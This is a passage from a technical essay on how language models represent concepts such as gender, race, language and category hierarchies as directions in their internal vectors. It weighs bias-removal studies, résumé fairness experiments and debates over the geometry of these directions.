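If the gender direction contained the whole association, removing it from the vectors for occupations would make them neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed it from every word that isn't gendered by definition, so that "nurse" had no component along it. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested what was left. They took the words with the strongest original associations and tried to recover from the corrected vectors whether each word had been on the male or the female side:

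| Test | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of sorting 1,000 words into two clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained on 1,000 words and tested on 4,000 | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Correlation between an occupation's original projection and its number of male-associated neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 |

After the removal, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg also tested GloVe vectors that other researchers had trained to concentrate gender in a single entry. The classifier still reached 96.53% accuracy without that entry. The tests used the words most strongly associated with gender, so accuracy would probably be lower for words with weaker associations.

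Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. The sample of nurses and engineers shows why removing the direction can't be enough. If we remove g from every person's vector, the vectors may contain nothing about gender itself, but o remains, and we can still guess gender correctly 90% of the time by assuming that every nurse is a woman and every engineer is a man.

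Methods that correct a model's output have a similar problem. *DSO* (2025) reports that existing steering methods reduce the overall stereotype gap but often increase the bias within individual occupations.

A model can also retain associations between correlated concepts internally when its answers look fair. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, computed steering vectors for a model's representation of its user's expertise, and confirmed that these vectors affect answers in question-answering and hiring tasks. In several open-weight models, the user's gender, race and socioeconomic status influenced this representation even where tests of the output found no difference between groups.

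### Recombining the parts of a representation

Since occupation can predict gender, we need a way to tell whether a direction has captured gender without requiring that everything correlated with gender disappear too. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes one and illustrates it with verbs. Suppose that a text contains only two verb forms, "goes" in 70% of cases and "walk" in 30%. "Go" is then always singular and "walk" always plural, so the choice of verb reveals number even after we remove exactly the direction for number. The remaining vector still contains 0.88 bits of information about number, all there was to begin with. To reach zero, we would have to remove the choice of verb as well.

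Their solution is to split each context vector h into a part h∥ in the proposed concept subspace and a part h⊥ at right angles to it, and then combine parts from different contexts as if they were independent:

q(h∥, h⊥) = p(h∥) · p(h⊥)

Here p gives the frequencies with which the model produces each part, and q gives those of the recombined vectors. The model then computes next-word probabilities for the new vectors. With the correct split, the example becomes:

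| | Singular, original | Plural, original | Singular, recombined | Plural, recombined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **go** | 70% | 0% | 49% | 21% |
| **walk** | 0% | 30% | 21% | 9% |

Both verbs are now singular 70% of the time, so the verb no longer gives any information about number. For the nurses and engineers, the same procedure would change the shares from 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% to 25% each. Guerner and colleagues call the new distribution counterfactual because it includes vectors the model would never produce from a text. Like causal separability, this distribution requires every combination to make sense.

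They define an erasure score of 1 − I_q(C; H⊥) / I(C; H). The numerator is the information that the non-concept part gives about the concept in the recombined vectors, and the denominator is the information in the original vectors. A score of 1 means the non-concept part has no influence of its own on the concept. A second score, encapsulation, uses the concept part in the numerator and measures how much of the information about the concept that part contains.

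For verb number in English, removing a single direction gave erasure scores of 0.78 in GPT-2 and 0.76 in LLaMA-2, and encapsulation scores of 0.52 and 0.55. Across all the concepts tested, the average was 0.64 for erasure and 0.50 for encapsulation. For opinions about food, noise and other aspects of restaurants, erasure usually scored much lower on the original vectors than on the recombined ones, in one case 0.27 against 0.74. Much of the information left after removal therefore came from correlated features, and removing the direction erased the concept more fully than a test on the original vectors would suggest.

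The recombined vectors can be used to judge a direction, but finding the best direction by this standard required too much computation. Guerner and colleagues therefore took their directions from LEACE, an existing concept-removal method that relies on the original, correlated vectors. They can't tell whether the scores are imperfect because of that correlation or because no single direction can represent the concept. They also tested only models from 2023 or earlier, and did not test gender and occupation.

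## Can gender or race be changed while everything else stays fixed?

A researcher can always change the words that signal a person's gender or race and leave the rest of a text alone. It is much less clear whether this amounts to changing the person's gender or race while everything else about the person stays fixed.

In one example from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), Claude 4 Sonnet evaluated the same résumé twice, once for "Tamika Williams (She/her)" and once for "Todd Baker (He/him)". It recommended interviewing Williams and rejected Baker.

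We can describe this swap as an intervention on the words, on the model's perception of the applicant, or on the applicant's actual race and gender. The first description is plainly correct, because only the name, the pronouns and the email address differ. The description in terms of perception is correct if the model infers race and gender from those words. To describe the swap as a change to the applicant, we have to suppose that Williams had been a white man all along and had still ended up with the same résumé. (The pair also changes race and gender together, so it can't show which of them affected the decision.)

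Park and colleagues' definition of a counterfactual pair requires only an intervention on words. For "king" and "queen", the concept can be the gender that the text expresses. A pronoun even determines an invented character's gender, since a monarch the story calls "she" is a woman. A name is only evidence of race, because a text about Tamika Williams could go on to say that she is white. The dispute matters when someone calls the resulting vector "race" or "gender" and uses it to draw conclusions about discrimination.

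### Can race be a cause if nobody can assign it?

The strictest position is "No causation without manipulation", a slogan that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, trace to the statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland, citing a 1986 paper by Holland. A manipulation is a change that an experimenter could specify and carry out. On this view, it makes no sense to speak of race as a cause of a hiring decision, because nobody can assign a race to a person at random, but the name on a résumé can be a cause because an experimenter can assign it.

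Other researchers, including the philosopher Clark Glymour and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, reply that something can be a cause even if we can't change it in practice. Nobody can remove the moon, for example, yet it causes the tides. Pearl requires only that the outcome would change if the cause had a different value.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, also consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They suggest that an intervention on race can be shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which might be possible alone even if nobody could carry out all of them together. It can also target one aspect of race, such as how others perceive it, as when researchers randomise the names on job applications.

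Researchers can treat race as a bundle of components, such as name, dialect, skin colour, neighbourhood and schooling. They can change some of these and measure the effect of each without intervening on race as a whole. But the separate effects need not add up to the effect of the bundle. Suppose an employer rejects applicants only if both the name and the address suggest that they are Black. For a rejected applicant, changing the name alone leads to an interview, and so does changing the address alone. Adding the two effects would count one interview twice. For an applicant whose name and address both suggest that they are white, changing either one alone has no effect.

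### Would the same person have the same résumé?

Kusner and colleagues define counterfactuals with a causal model, which is a set of equations for how a person's features come about. The protected attribute A might be race, X stands for the other observed features, and U stands for background factors that nobody observes. To work out what would have happened to someone with a different A, one infers U from the person's actual features, replaces A, and recomputes everything that depends on it. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every alternative value a′,

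P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript A←a′ means that A is set to a′. In words, the prediction for this person would have the same distribution if A had been different.

Only the background factors U stay fixed, while features that depend on A can change. In one of their examples, drivers of a certain race are more likely to own red cars but no more likely to drive aggressively or have accidents. The counterfactual version of a driver may therefore own a car of a different colour. An insurer that charges more for red cars violates the criterion even if it never records race.

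A résumé experiment does the opposite and holds X fixed. An equation that Kusner and colleagues use, X = A + U, shows the difference. In an invented example, X is the strength of a résumé, and A is 1 for a group with better access to good schools and 0 for everyone else.

| | A | U | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| the applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| the same applicant with a different A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| the same résumé with a different name | 0 | 3 | 3 |

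The résumé with a different name belongs to someone with a stronger background, who achieved the same record without the advantage. An employer who prefers this applicant might be responding to the difference in U. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point in general terms. If X depends on A, changing A for one person also changes X, so holding X fixed means comparing different people who have the same features.

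They also suggest reading the counterfactual as a comparison between two hypothetical people with the same U. This avoids the question of whether someone with a different race would still be the same person. It doesn't make the equations testable, though, because different equations can fit the same data and imply different counterfactuals. Loftus and colleagues accept this and argue that writing the equations down at least opens the assumptions to criticism.

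Comparing a reader's responses to texts that differ only in a name shows how the name affects those responses. This is a reasonable thing to measure in a test of hiring discrimination, but it doesn't show how the applicant's life would have gone if their gender or race had been different.

### Features that may be part of the category

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the causal model itself, extending Kohler-Hausmann's earlier argument about discrimination in law and social science. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the ones that were harder to get into. A standard causal diagram has arrows from sex to department, from sex to admission and from department to admission. To find the direct effect of sex on admission,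 one varies sex while holding the department fixed.

This calculation requires modularity, the assumption that each arrow represents a separate mechanism and that changing one leaves the others as they were. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex, as a social category, isn't modular. In their view, more men applying to mathematics departments and people seeing mathematics as suited to men are part of what being a man or a woman means in our society, rather than separate effects of sex. Without these patterns, the category would have a different meaning, and we couldn't assume that it would affect admissions in the same way.

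They compare this with being Catholic. Individual Catholics can skip Mass or reject the Pope's infallibility, and an experimenter could describe such a person to an employer and record the employer's decision. But if every Catholic gave up Sunday Mass for Saturday services at a synagogue, Catholicism would be a different religion, while a modular diagram would treat "Catholic" as unchanged. Experiments with altered descriptions are therefore still possible, and the objection is to how people interpret them.

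They also argue that rejecting applicants for having attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but not wrong in the particular way that sex discrimination is, because no wider social pattern depends on earlobes. If sex were a bare trait like this, we would have no special reason to worry about sex discrimination. They conclude that our concern is with the category together with the social practices around it.

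In the example of nurses and engineers in section 7, matching on occupation reduced the difference between women and men from g + 0.8o to g. A modular causal model treats the 0.8o term as a confound. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, part of that term may belong to gender as a social category, so matching on occupation could remove some of what the researcher wants to study. Matching on every associated trait might leave little more than the difference between the words "she" and "he".

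Pearl answers doubts about modularity by saying that we can suppose a variable fixed even if we have no tool for fixing it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that a social category turns into something else when we try, just as a water molecule becomes a hydroxide ion when it loses a hydrogen atom. Their case is weaker on which features are part of a category. They propose diagrams to show this but give no method for deciding what goes into them, so we can't tell how much of the 0.8o to keep. Their argument also concerns categories in society. Experiments can answer the separate question of whether a language model can change "he" to "she" without making "nurse" more likely.

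### Whose perception of race?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reject the suggestion that one can intervene on perceived race instead. They argue that people have no single shared perception of race, and that we need to say what race is before we can say what it means to perceive it. They consider three views:

| View of race | Why a counterfactual about race is a problem |
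|---|---|
| Races are biological groups | the counterfactual makes sense, but the view is scientifically outdated |
| Races don't exist | there is nothing to change |
| Races are products of history and power | race can't vary separately from the social injustice that gives the concept its purpose |

They conclude that counterfactual fairness probably commits its users to the biological view, which many of them would reject.

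Kasirzadeh and Smart also argue that such counterfactuals are vague. Take the statement "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan." On one standard account, it is true if she gets the loan in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which she isn't Latina. Depending on how we judge similarity, those could be worlds in which only her application form differs, or worlds in which she also had different ancestors and grew up in a different neighbourhood. The statement could be true on one choice and false on the other. They ask researchers to state and justify their view of race and their standard of similarity, not to give up all counterfactuals of this kind.

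Both objections are weaker against text pairs for a language model. A pair shows exactly which details change, so nobody has to choose among possible worlds. Only one model processes the text, so researchers don't have to assume that everyone perceives race alike. They can test whether different cues for race affect the model's vectors in the same way. But the model learned from text by people with different ideas of race, so it may have several representations of race that a single label would hide.

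### Keeping the category and changing earlier conditions

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) avoid intervening on race or gender. They use backtracking counterfactuals, which keep a person's race or gender fixed and vary the earlier conditions that could have led to a different result. For Nora, a Latina loan applicant, the question is what else would have had to be different for her to get the loan, rather than what would have happened if she hadn't been Latina. The method doesn't require modularity because all the causal mechanisms stay as they are.

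In one of their examples, an employer makes an offer to everyone in the majority group, but to members of the minority only if their qualification score X is above zero. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We can draw a new score for each person from that distribution and keep only the scores that lead to an offer. The kept scores average 0 for the majority, because every score qualifies, and √(2/π), or about 0.80, for the minority, because only positive scores do. The gap shows that the employer demands more of the minority, and we found it without changing anyone's group.

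The result depends on which conditions count as a person's opportunities. Bynum and colleagues used real records to test four ways of predicting law students' grades. When they counted the entrance exam score as an opportunity, none met their standard for equal opportunity, not even the one that guessed at random. They argue that no predictor can make up for unequal opportunities and that the process behind the inequality has to change.

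Backtracking can't produce a race direction because both members of a pair would have the same race. One could still adapt it to language models by taking a résumé that a model rejects and finding the smallest improvement that gets it accepted, without changing the name. If résumés with one group's names needed larger improvements than résumés with another's, that would be evidence of unequal treatment.

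### What else does a name signal?

English has many word pairs that differ in gender, such as "king" and "queen", but few that differ in race. "Black" and "white" are also colours, and writers often don't mention that a person is white. Researchers therefore tend to signal race with names, which fit naturally into a résumé or a loan application. Karvonen and Marks cite Bertrand and Mullainathan's well-known field experiment, "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?", as a model for such tests.

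But names also signal class, age and region. For example, if one list has more names that were popular in a certain decade, it also suggests people of a different age.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) inserted 200 names from five racial or ethnic groups into 211 short biographies and tested 19 models. The names came from US voter registration records, which give the probability that people with a certain first name belong to each group. The researchers took the 1,000 most frequent names for each group and embedded them with a text embedding model. They also embedded phrases such as "Black American community" and averaged the vectors for each group to get its anchor. They measured a name's distinctiveness as its cosine similarity with its own group's anchor minus its highest cosine similarity with any other anchor. For each group, they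 kept the 20 most distinctive male names and the 20 most distinctive female names.

This procedure finds names that an embedding model links strongly with one group, but it doesn't match the names on class, age or region. Choosing the most distinctive names could even increase these differences between groups, because a name may be distinctive partly because it is associated with a certain region or class. The voter records also have no separate column for Arab or Middle Eastern names, one of the study's five groups. Those names presumably came from the "Other" column, so their classification depends heavily on the embedding model.

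*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used a placebo test to check that a race vector reflects more than a change of name. The researchers built the race vector by averaging the differences between a model's internal states for paired prompts with names from different racial groups. For the placebo, they paired white names with other white names and Black names with other Black names. The placebo vectors were much shorter than the race vector, and adding them to the model turned far fewer approvals into denials. The researchers conclude that ordinary variation between names can't explain the race vector's effect.

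That conclusion seems right, but the test can't show that the vector represents race alone. Suppose the lists differ by r + c, where r is race and c is class. Two random lists of white names would match on average in race and class, so r and c would cancel. The placebo vector would be short whether or not class contributes to the main vector. A better placebo for class would compare names of the same race that suggest different classes, isolating c.

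### A race direction tested on résumés

Karvonen and Marks tested whether language models treat job applicants differently by race and gender, and whether removing a direction from the model prevents this. They used 111 real résumés for information technology jobs and changed only the names and pronouns. Each prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, date from 2025 or earlier and are no longer current.

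Karvonen and Marks tested four open models with simple prompts and found racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. The bias returned when they added a real company's name, locations and description of its culture. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. Three commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points when answering only yes or no. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. It persisted after the researchers removed the text about diversity from the company description.

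A difference in interview rates measures only the net effect. Loftus and colleagues give an example in which changing race reverses the prediction for every individual, half in each direction, so the average effect is zero. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's net gap was 10 to 11 points, while 63 résumés received different decisions depending on the race or gender signalled. Some of these changes could be random, since a model may give different answers to the same prompt. None of the model's written explanations for the 63 résumés mentioned race or gender.

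To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks computed race and gender directions from a separate set of 116 artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit. These scenarios indicate race and gender through names and pronouns or state them outright. At each layer, the researchers averaged the model's activations over all tokens for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and divided each entry by its standard deviation. They then scaled the result to length one, which gives a direction u. Let b be the midpoint between the two groups' average projections onto u. During the résumé test, they changed every activation v to

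v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

and did this for both race and gender. If the average projection is 4 for one group and 2 for the other, for instance, every activation ends up with a projection of 3. The model can then no longer tell the groups apart by that projection.

The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The directions came from artificial scenarios but also worked on real résumés, so they capture more than the wording of the scenarios. Not every race representation transfers this well. Karvonen and Marks report that another method, used by Nguyen and Tan (2025), halved racial bias in two smaller models but generalised poorly across prompt templates.

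The best evidence that the race direction captures more than names comes from a test with colleges. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added an alumni group to each résumé. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to signal a Black applicant, and Georgetown and Emory, in the same two cities, to signal a white one. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, and the edit greatly reduced this bias, even though its directions came from other cues. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus, but they take the fact that the edit worked as evidence that the models inferred race.

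This supports a shared representation of race, but not conclusively. If both names and colleges also signal class, a direction that mixes race with class would transfer too. Morehouse is a men's college, so it also signals gender, and the edit removes the gender direction along with the race direction.

The edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate with realistic prompts from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But moving both groups to a midpoint should lower one group's rate about as much as it raises the other's, so the 13.5-point rise suggests that the edit may also have changed how the model judges applicants in general.

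A race direction built from dialect may represent something different from one built from names. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* computes a race vector from sentences in African American Language and White Mainstream English. These sentences are in the first person, so the vector concerns how a writer sounds, and it may include formality. A name in a résumé identifies the person the text is about. Comparing the name and dialect vectors in one model would help test whether they represent the same concept. Their cosine would be about zero if they shared nothing. It would be 0.5 if each vector were the sum of a shared race component and a separate component, with all three components orthogonal and equal in length.

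A model's representation of race may also include place and culture. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) identifies model components that respond to cues for Black or African American identity and promote words such as "Mississippi", "Louisiana", "Haiti", "Nigeria", "Memphis" and "Jazz". A researcher who wants to isolate race would treat these associations as confounds, but on Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, some could be part of the category.

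### What can a direction from names or pronouns represent?

The same vector supports different claims depending on which position one accepts:

| Position | Direction from names | Direction from pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Only what an experimenter can assign is a cause | the effect of swapping these names | the effect of swapping "he" and "she" |
| One can intervene on perceived race or gender (Kusner and colleagues) | the race that the model infers, if other cues agree and the names match in class, age and region | the gender that the text states |
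| Race and gender are bundles of components | one component of race | one component of gender |
| Social patterns are part of the category (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann) | a signal of race, whose links with class or place may belong to the category | a signal of gender, whose links with occupation may belong to the category |
| The researcher must first say what race or gender is (Kasirzadeh and Smart) | depends on the stated view of race | depends on the stated view of gender |
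| The category stays fixed (Bynum and colleagues) | no race direction | no gender direction |

Experiments on a model could at most justify labelling a direction "perceived race", and Karvonen and Marks' college test is a step towards that. A stronger test would use names matched on class, age and region, and would check whether names, dialect and explicit statements of race give similar directions. For gender, pronouns are a better starting point than names, because they state a person's gender and carry less information about class or age. Measuring the vectors cannot settle whether an association with nursing or Mississippi is part of the category, because people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about what to call the direction.

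## What happens when concepts exclude, contain or constrain one another?

Some concepts can't vary independently. A text in French isn't also in Russian, a dog is always an animal, and a German noun always starts with a capital letter. In each case, at least one combination of values has no corresponding output, so the concepts aren't causally separable. The angles between their directions can still look just like those between separable concepts.

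### Language as one variable with many values

English⇒French and English⇒Russian aren't separable because both are parts of a single variable, language (section 2). Suppose that a model represents English, French, German and Spanish by vectors e, f, g and s, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another. Translating from English to French adds f − e, and translating from French to German adds g − f. Then

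(f − e)·(g − f) = −f·f = −1

Both differences have length √2, so the cosine is −1/2. English⇒French and German⇒Spanish share no language, so (f − e)·(s − g) = 0. The four languages sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, a pyramid with four equal triangular faces. The contrasts are its edges, and only opposite edges are perpendicular.

In 2023, Park and colleagues found roughly this pattern in LLaMA-2. Their heatmap shows the absolute value of the causal inner product for every pair among 27 concepts. Because they ordered the concepts by kind, the overlaps form blocks along the diagonal, including one for the ten verb concepts and one for the four language contrasts. The verb concepts overlap for a similar reason. Adding "-s" and adding "-ing" both start from the bare verb, and no verb form has both endings, so these contrasts also meet at a corner.

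The right angle between English⇒French and German⇒Spanish means only that steering from English to French leaves the odds of a Spanish word against its German translation unchanged. It doesn't show that the two contrasts are separable. Filling their four cells would take words that are both English and German, both English and Spanish, and so on, so all four cells are empty. For English⇒French and English⇒Russian, one cell can be filled, where both values are English, yet their directions should overlap.

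### Eight languages in newer models

Marinov and colleagues studied four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), which give 28 pairwise contrasts. They took translations from a bilingual lexicon and Google Translate and kept only single-token words. In leave-one-out tests on Qwen3-4B, agreement among the word pairs was lowest for closely related or underrepresented languages. Dutch and Swedish, for example, showed a weak but non-random signal.

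The 28 contrasts are differences between eight points, one for each language, so only seven of them are independent. For example, the step from English to German equals the step from English to French plus the step from French to German. This holds only approximately, because each contrast has its own word list. Of the 378 pairs of contrasts, 168 share a language and 210 don't. In a perfectly regular arrangement, the two contrasts in each of those 210 pairs would be at right angles, and in most of them they nearly were.

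The exceptions followed linguistic similarity, which the same algebra can explain. With i for Italian and p for Portuguese,

(s − f)·(p − i) = s·p − s·i − f·p + f·i

If all four languages are equally similar, the terms cancel and the cosine between French⇒Spanish and Italian⇒Portuguese is 0. If Spanish and Portuguese have a dot product of 0.5 and every other pair has a dot product of 0, the cosine is 0.25. This fits another result for Qwen3-4B, in which the Italian⇒Portuguese direction partly separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones. The male⇒female and German⇒English directions did not separate them.

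Steering had less effect on generated text than on the odds between words. When Marinov and colleagues added language directions to context embeddings, the log-odds moved towards the target language, more or less steadily as the steering got stronger. This result is close to guaranteed if the steering vector comes from the causal inner product, because the shift for each word pair is then proportional to the projection of its difference vector onto the concept direction, and the histograms had already shown those projections. Control over whole generated texts was limited and depended heavily on tokenization and context. The study covers only two language families, both written in the Latin alphabet.

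### German nouns and capital letters

A constraint can apply to some words and not to others. German spelling leaves a cell empty for nouns but not for adjectives:

| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| **noun, lower case** | friend | none |
| **noun, capitalised** | Friend | Freund |
| **adjective, lower case** | good | gut |
| **adjective, capitalised** | Good | Gut |

Let l and c be perpendicular unit vectors, with l the change of language from French to German and c the change to a capital letter. If 60% of the French⇒German pairs are nouns, capitalized in German but not in French, the mean difference is l + 0.6c, and its cosine with c is 0.51. For German⇒Spanish the cosine is negative because the capital disappears, and for French⇒Spanish it is zero. This agrees with the overlaps in the 2023 heatmap (section 4), though the heatmap shows absolute values and so can't confirm the signs.

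A researcher could find the source of the overlap by computing French⇒German from adjectives and verbs alone. If the overlap disappeared, it came from the nouns in the list. If some remained, the model's vectors for German words would include some information about capitalisation even where the spelling rule doesn't apply. Neither study reports this comparison.

### A vector for "is an animal"

Containment causes a different problem for counterfactual pairs, because "dog" has no non-animal counterpart. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the definition to such cases by replacing the pairs with a set of tokens, such as all words for animals. One category is subordinate to another if its set lies inside the other's, as words for mammals lie inside words for animals.

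When one concept contains others, a steering vector must also leave the relative probabilities of the subordinate categories unchanged. Adding the animal vector ℓ_animal to a context must still make animals more likely and leave separable concepts alone, but it must not change how likely mammals are relative to birds. A vector that favoured mammals over birds would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

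This requirement gives the vector a length as well as a direction. Write v(y) for the vector of word y after whitening (section 2). "Dog" and "cat" form a contrast within the animals, so adding ℓ_animal mustn't change the odds between them. By the softmax rule, the change in their log-odds is

ℓ_animal·v(dog) − ℓ_animal·v(cat) = 0

Every animal word therefore has the same dot product with ℓ_animal. By the same argument, all other words share a lower value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Park and colleagues then scale ℓ_animal so that its dot product with each animal word equals its own squared length. Because the vectors now have fixed lengths, they can be subtracted, and ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal represents mammal⇒bird.

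The theorem on hierarchies follows:

ℓ_animal·(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

ℓ_animal·(ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal) = 0

The difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal represents the contrast between other animals and mammals. This contrast must stay fixed when "animal" becomes more likely, so the difference is perpendicular to ℓ_animal. For the same reason, plant⇒animal is perpendicular to mammal⇒bird. In a two-dimensional example, all mammal words are at (1, 1), all bird words are at (1, −1) and all other words are at (0, 0). Then ℓ_animal = (1, 0), ℓ_mammal = (1, 1) and ℓ_bird = (1, −1). The difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to ℓ_animal.

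A concept with several values, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, is represented by a polytope, a shape with one vector at each corner. Park and colleagues prove that this polytope is a simplex (a triangle for three values, a tetrahedron for four) if the values exclude one another and the model can give them any probabilities. Three vectors on a single line would not allow every combination of probabilities, because any step along the line that made one value more likely would also change the odds between the other two.

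### A test on 957 categories

Park and colleagues tested the theory on WordNet, which arranges sets of synonyms in a hierarchy. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a model from 2024. They repeated the noun tests on LLaMA-3-8B, also from 2024, and got similar results.

For each category, Park and colleagues used a form of linear discriminant analysis to find a vector onto which the category's words all project at nearly the same point, well away from other words. They fitted the vector to 70% of the category's words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, held-out members of most categories averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the average for held-out members fell to about 0. The result for held-out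 members is the best evidence in the study, because those words played no part in fitting the vector.

The predicted right angles between a category's vector and the step to its subcategory also appeared, but only under the causal inner product. Park and colleagues then calculated what would happen to the log-odds between words if they added a higher-level contrast to a context:

| Contrast added | Change in its own log-odds | Contrast inside one of its categories | Change in that contrast's log-odds |
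|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages in the last column are close to zero, but the standard deviations are not. A shift of 1.22 multiplies or divides the odds by about 3.4, so the odds change noticeably for many individual pairs of a mammal and a reptile.

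Another finding fits the theory less well than Park and colleagues suggest. Vectors for related categories, such as mammal and bird, had clearly positive cosines. They attribute this to the animal component that both vectors contain. But in the two-dimensional example, which satisfies the theory exactly, ℓ_mammal and ℓ_bird are perpendicular. After whitening, the dot product of two concept vectors equals the covariance of the words' projections onto them (section 7). If only mammals scored on one vector and only birds on the other, that covariance would be slightly negative. The positive cosines mean that words that score high for "mammal" also tend to score high for "bird", so the real vectors separate the two categories less cleanly than the theory requires.

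### The same shapes from nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, develop the objection from section 2 that such geometry appears almost everywhere. They ran the original code on new word lists. One list sorted words by emotion, and joy appeared to be at right angles to sadness, although they expected opposites to point in opposite directions. Another list had five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated objects, and produced the same right angles and simplexes as the animals did. The animal categories still produced this geometry when the researchers replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones.

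A made-up hierarchy shows why. Suppose that whitening makes the vectors for the tokens a, b and c perpendicular, each with length 1. Call all three tokens "bleggs" and call a, on its own, a "lant". If a category's vector is the average of its members, then

ℓ_blegg·ℓ_lant = 1/3 and ℓ_blegg·ℓ_blegg = 3 · (1/9) = 1/3

so ℓ_blegg·(ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 0, as the theorem predicts for animals and mammals. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the members instead, which would give −2, but the average repairs their example.) Whitening can't make all of Gemma's 256,000 tokens perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions, but random vectors in so large a space come close (section 2).

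Simplexes are even easier to get, since four random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie in one plane. This weakens one result of the 2026 language study, in which Marinov and colleagues found that the four Germanic languages form a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to the vector for "Germanic", and found similar figures for the Romance languages. They report no comparison with made-up families, which would probably have given the same shape. Their observation that related languages sit closer together within the figure is more informative about the model.

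The pictures of real and nonsense categories look alike partly because Park and colleagues fitted the vectors to all the words in the plots. For any hundred words in 2,048 dimensions, there is almost always a vector that has the same dot product with each of them, so a hundred random objects can line up as neatly as a hundred animals.

### The reply and its controls

Park, the first author, replied that the emotion plot didn't use a vector for joy. When he estimated both vectors, he found a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and the difference between the two. The second value rules out the supposed right angle between sadness and that difference. His theory also doesn't require opposite emotions to have opposite vectors, since both are emotions. He agreed that the first version of the paper lacked baselines and pointed to three new ones.

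The first baseline replaces each category's parent with a random category. The cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference is then far from zero, which Park takes as evidence that high dimensions alone don't explain the result. But if the random parent p and the child z are perpendicular and equally long, p·(z − p) is −p·p and the cosine is −0.71, so the baseline cosine would be far from zero for nonsense categories too.

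The right angles remained when the word vectors were shuffled, which is a harder test. Park accepts that putting one set of words inside another is enough to produce right angles, even if the smaller set consists of unrelated words such as "dog", "sandwich" and "running".

To separate meaning from set inclusion, the revised paper also estimates each category from its own random 70% of words, so that a child's sample no longer lies inside its parent's. The cosines dropped to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with real ones. We can reproduce the drop with simple averages of random perpendicular vectors. The expected cosine is about −0.24 if the child has half of its parent's words and −0.16 if it has a quarter, because the two samples share too few words. Real categories avoid the drop because their words have something in common that is present in both samples.

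Golechha and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". The right angles and simplexes on their own are close to trivial, but the success on held-out words and the split-sample result are not. These last two results show that the vectors for animal words share a component, but they don't test whether two concepts can vary independently.

### Reading separability from angles

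Park and colleagues' own theorem shows that two concept directions can be at right angles without the concepts being separable. It puts "animal" at right angles to mammal⇒bird, although no word names a mammal that isn't an animal. Under the theory, a right angle can come from separability or containment, and the language contrasts add a case in which the concepts exclude each other completely. Overlapping directions don't prove that concepts are inseparable, either. Language and capitalisation are separable for German adjectives, but a list of nouns can still make their directions overlap.

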